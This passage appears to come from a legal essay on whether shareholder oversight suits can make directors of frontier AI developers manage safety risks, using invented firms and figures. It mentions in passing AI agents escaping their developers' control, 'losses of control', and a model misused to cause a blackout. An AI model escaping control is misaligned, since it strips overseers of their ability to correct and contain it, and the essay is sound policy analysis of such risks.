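|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk mission critical? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
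| Did the company break the law? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of claim | No-system | Red-flag | Law-breaking |
| Evidence of bad faith | Silence on a central risk | Weak, because the board backed a remedy | A written warning and a vote |
| Can a shareholder sue without asking the board? | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Did the directors' conduct cause the loss? | Disputed | Disputed | Probably |
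| Likely result | Survives, then settles | Dismissed | Survives, with a good chance at trial |

Pellworth's directors would say that they had relied on the framework. Blue Bell's directors had safety manuals, but these did not protect them from liability, because nobody used the manuals to tell the board anything. SB 53 weakens the defense further by requiring large developers to share employees' reports of danger, and the company's responses, with directors at least once a quarter. If Pellworth did this, its directors had information about safety and apparently never discussed it. If it did not, the company broke the law again. The shareholder's main difficulty would come later, in proving that a board with proper reports would have stopped the sale.

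The Tarnside case resembles the Boeing case about faulty stamping, except that Tarnside had the simple remedy of holding a model back until the test was finished. The result might therefore change if the committee had known that the third test was also incomplete. Letting the sale go ahead would then look more like the delay over overdraft fees at Regions.

Oxmoor's directors have almost no defence. It does not matter that the fine was tiny, or that they sincerely thought the model would do more good than harm. A public benefit corporation may balance profit against other interests, but it still may not break the law. The shareholder's problem would be getting the memo. Delaware's 2025 statute would ordinarily let her see it because it is a board paper, but Oxmoor could try to redact it as legal advice, as Regions did.

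Now suppose that Oxmoor's revenue had been $400 million, so that it did not have to publish a framework and was free to ignore its own policy. The directors read the same warning about the weak safeguards and vote the same way. Unless another law forbade the sale, they would have made an informed business decision, and the shareholder would probably lose, even though the city suffered the same blackout.

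### When the public loses more than the company

Even if the directors lose, they pay for the company's loss rather than the public's. Suppose that the attack using Oxmoor's model had disabled electricity across several countries for weeks, with these results:

| | Invented amount |
|---|---|
| Harm to people and businesses outside Oxmoor | $600 billion |
| Oxmoor's market value before the disaster | $80 billion |
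| Assets left to sell afterwards | $12 billion |
| Oxmoor's liability insurance | $3 billion |
| Directors' liability insurance | $500 million |
| Directors' combined personal wealth | $200 million |

Oxmoor goes bankrupt, and the victims can collect at most $15 billion from its assets and insurance, or 2.5% of what they lost. A bankruptcy trustee sues the directors and wins. Because Oxmoor is bankrupt, the money goes to its creditors, including the victims, but the suit can add no more than $700 million, or about 0.1% of the harm. If the insurer refuses to pay because a court has found that the directors acted in bad faith, the suit adds $200 million.

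The gap also distorts decisions before anything goes wrong. Suppose the directors had put the chance of this disaster at 1%, and a six-month delay would have removed the danger at a cost of $2 billion. The expected harm to outsiders is $6 billion, so society would clearly be better off with the delay. But shareholders can lose at most the $80 billion their company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $800 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. A board that looked only at shareholders' interests would release the model. If the release was lawful, the directors would have acted loyally, and the oversight duty would not apply to their decision.

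Insurance against claims by victims could narrow the gap, since insurers would charge more for riskier conduct. But as Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits point out, Anthropic told investors in its November stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company pays no premium for the part of the risk that insurers won't cover.

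Smaller incidents can also do more harm than a derivative suit can recover. Such a suit recovers only what an incident cost the company, and an AI attack that hurts other organisations may cost the AI's developer very little. The nonprofit that sued in September calls this "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions. California, for example, is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of its two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be up to $400,000. It might be far larger if the court counted violations differently or made OpenAI give up profits.

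### Suing before the disaster, and after the worst one

Shareholders generally bring oversight suits after the company has suffered a loss. That works tolerably well when a company sells contaminated food, because it can still compensate its shareholders and other companies can learn from the case. It would not work if an AI system killed most of humanity, because there might be no shareholder left to bring a suit, no court to hear it and nothing worth paying in damages.

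Other kinds of suit can begin earlier. The four nonprofits want a court order against the developers' unfair and unlawful practices, and Bonta wants one that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Neither has to show that directors acted in bad faith or that the company lost money. In a suit filed in June, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to the people of Florida. A derivative suit cannot do that because it recovers only the company's own losses. All of these cases are at an early stage, and a judge may decide that some of the claims go further than the law allows.

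A shareholder's best tool before a disaster is a demand to inspect the company's records, which does not require proof that the company has suffered a large loss. Minutes showing that the board had never discussed escapes by the company's AI agents would embarrass the directors and might push them to act. However, a shareholder who expects to profit from the next model may choose not to make the demand.

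### Could the threat of a suit still make boards more careful?

Supporters of the duty can reply that its value does not depend on compensating anyone. Shapira's argument about embarrassing testimony and emails applies here, since a director of a frontier developer is likely to have a reputation worth protecting. The threatened liability does not have to match the size of the catastrophe either, because a board that sets up proper reporting for fear of a suit over a $300 million accident will hear through the same channels about dangers that could cost far more.

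That argument is strongest for boards like Pellworth's, because arranging to hear about safety takes little effort and a director has little to lose by it. It is weaker for a well-informed board deciding whether to delay a release, because the business judgment rule protects a lawful release. Damages are also a weak deterrent against the gravest risks. A director who is willing to gamble with her own life will not be stopped by the thought of a lawsuit, and one who believes that a more reckless competitor will otherwise develop the technology first may think that going ahead reduces the danger.

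Insurers could add some pressure by asking a developer's board for its safety reports before renewing the directors' cover. But their interest is limited to the claims they might have to pay. In the Oxmoor example, the insurer could lose $500 million, so it would have reason to care about a 1% chance of disaster, but no more than if the public's loss were a thousand times smaller. Directors also have less to fear from a suit when insurers pay for settlements.

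Liability may also discourage companies from fixing problems, as Shapira warned, or even from looking for them. A developer that searches its old logs for escaped agents takes a legal risk, because a plaintiff may later read its record of any incident it finds. The door-plug ruling reduces that risk but does not remove it, because a report of a clear legal violation can still be a red flag.

Bubb and Cohen's proposal would considerably increase the threat of liability. It would create a separate duty to monitor legal compliance and make directors liable for gross negligence in that duty, so Pellworth's shareholders would not have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting SB 53. A Tarnside director might also be liable if a court thought it reckless to trust a checklist after two violations. The proposal would not cover a dangerous release that no law forbids. It would also increase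 the liability risk of breaking a promise in a safety framework, and a developer could respond by promising less.
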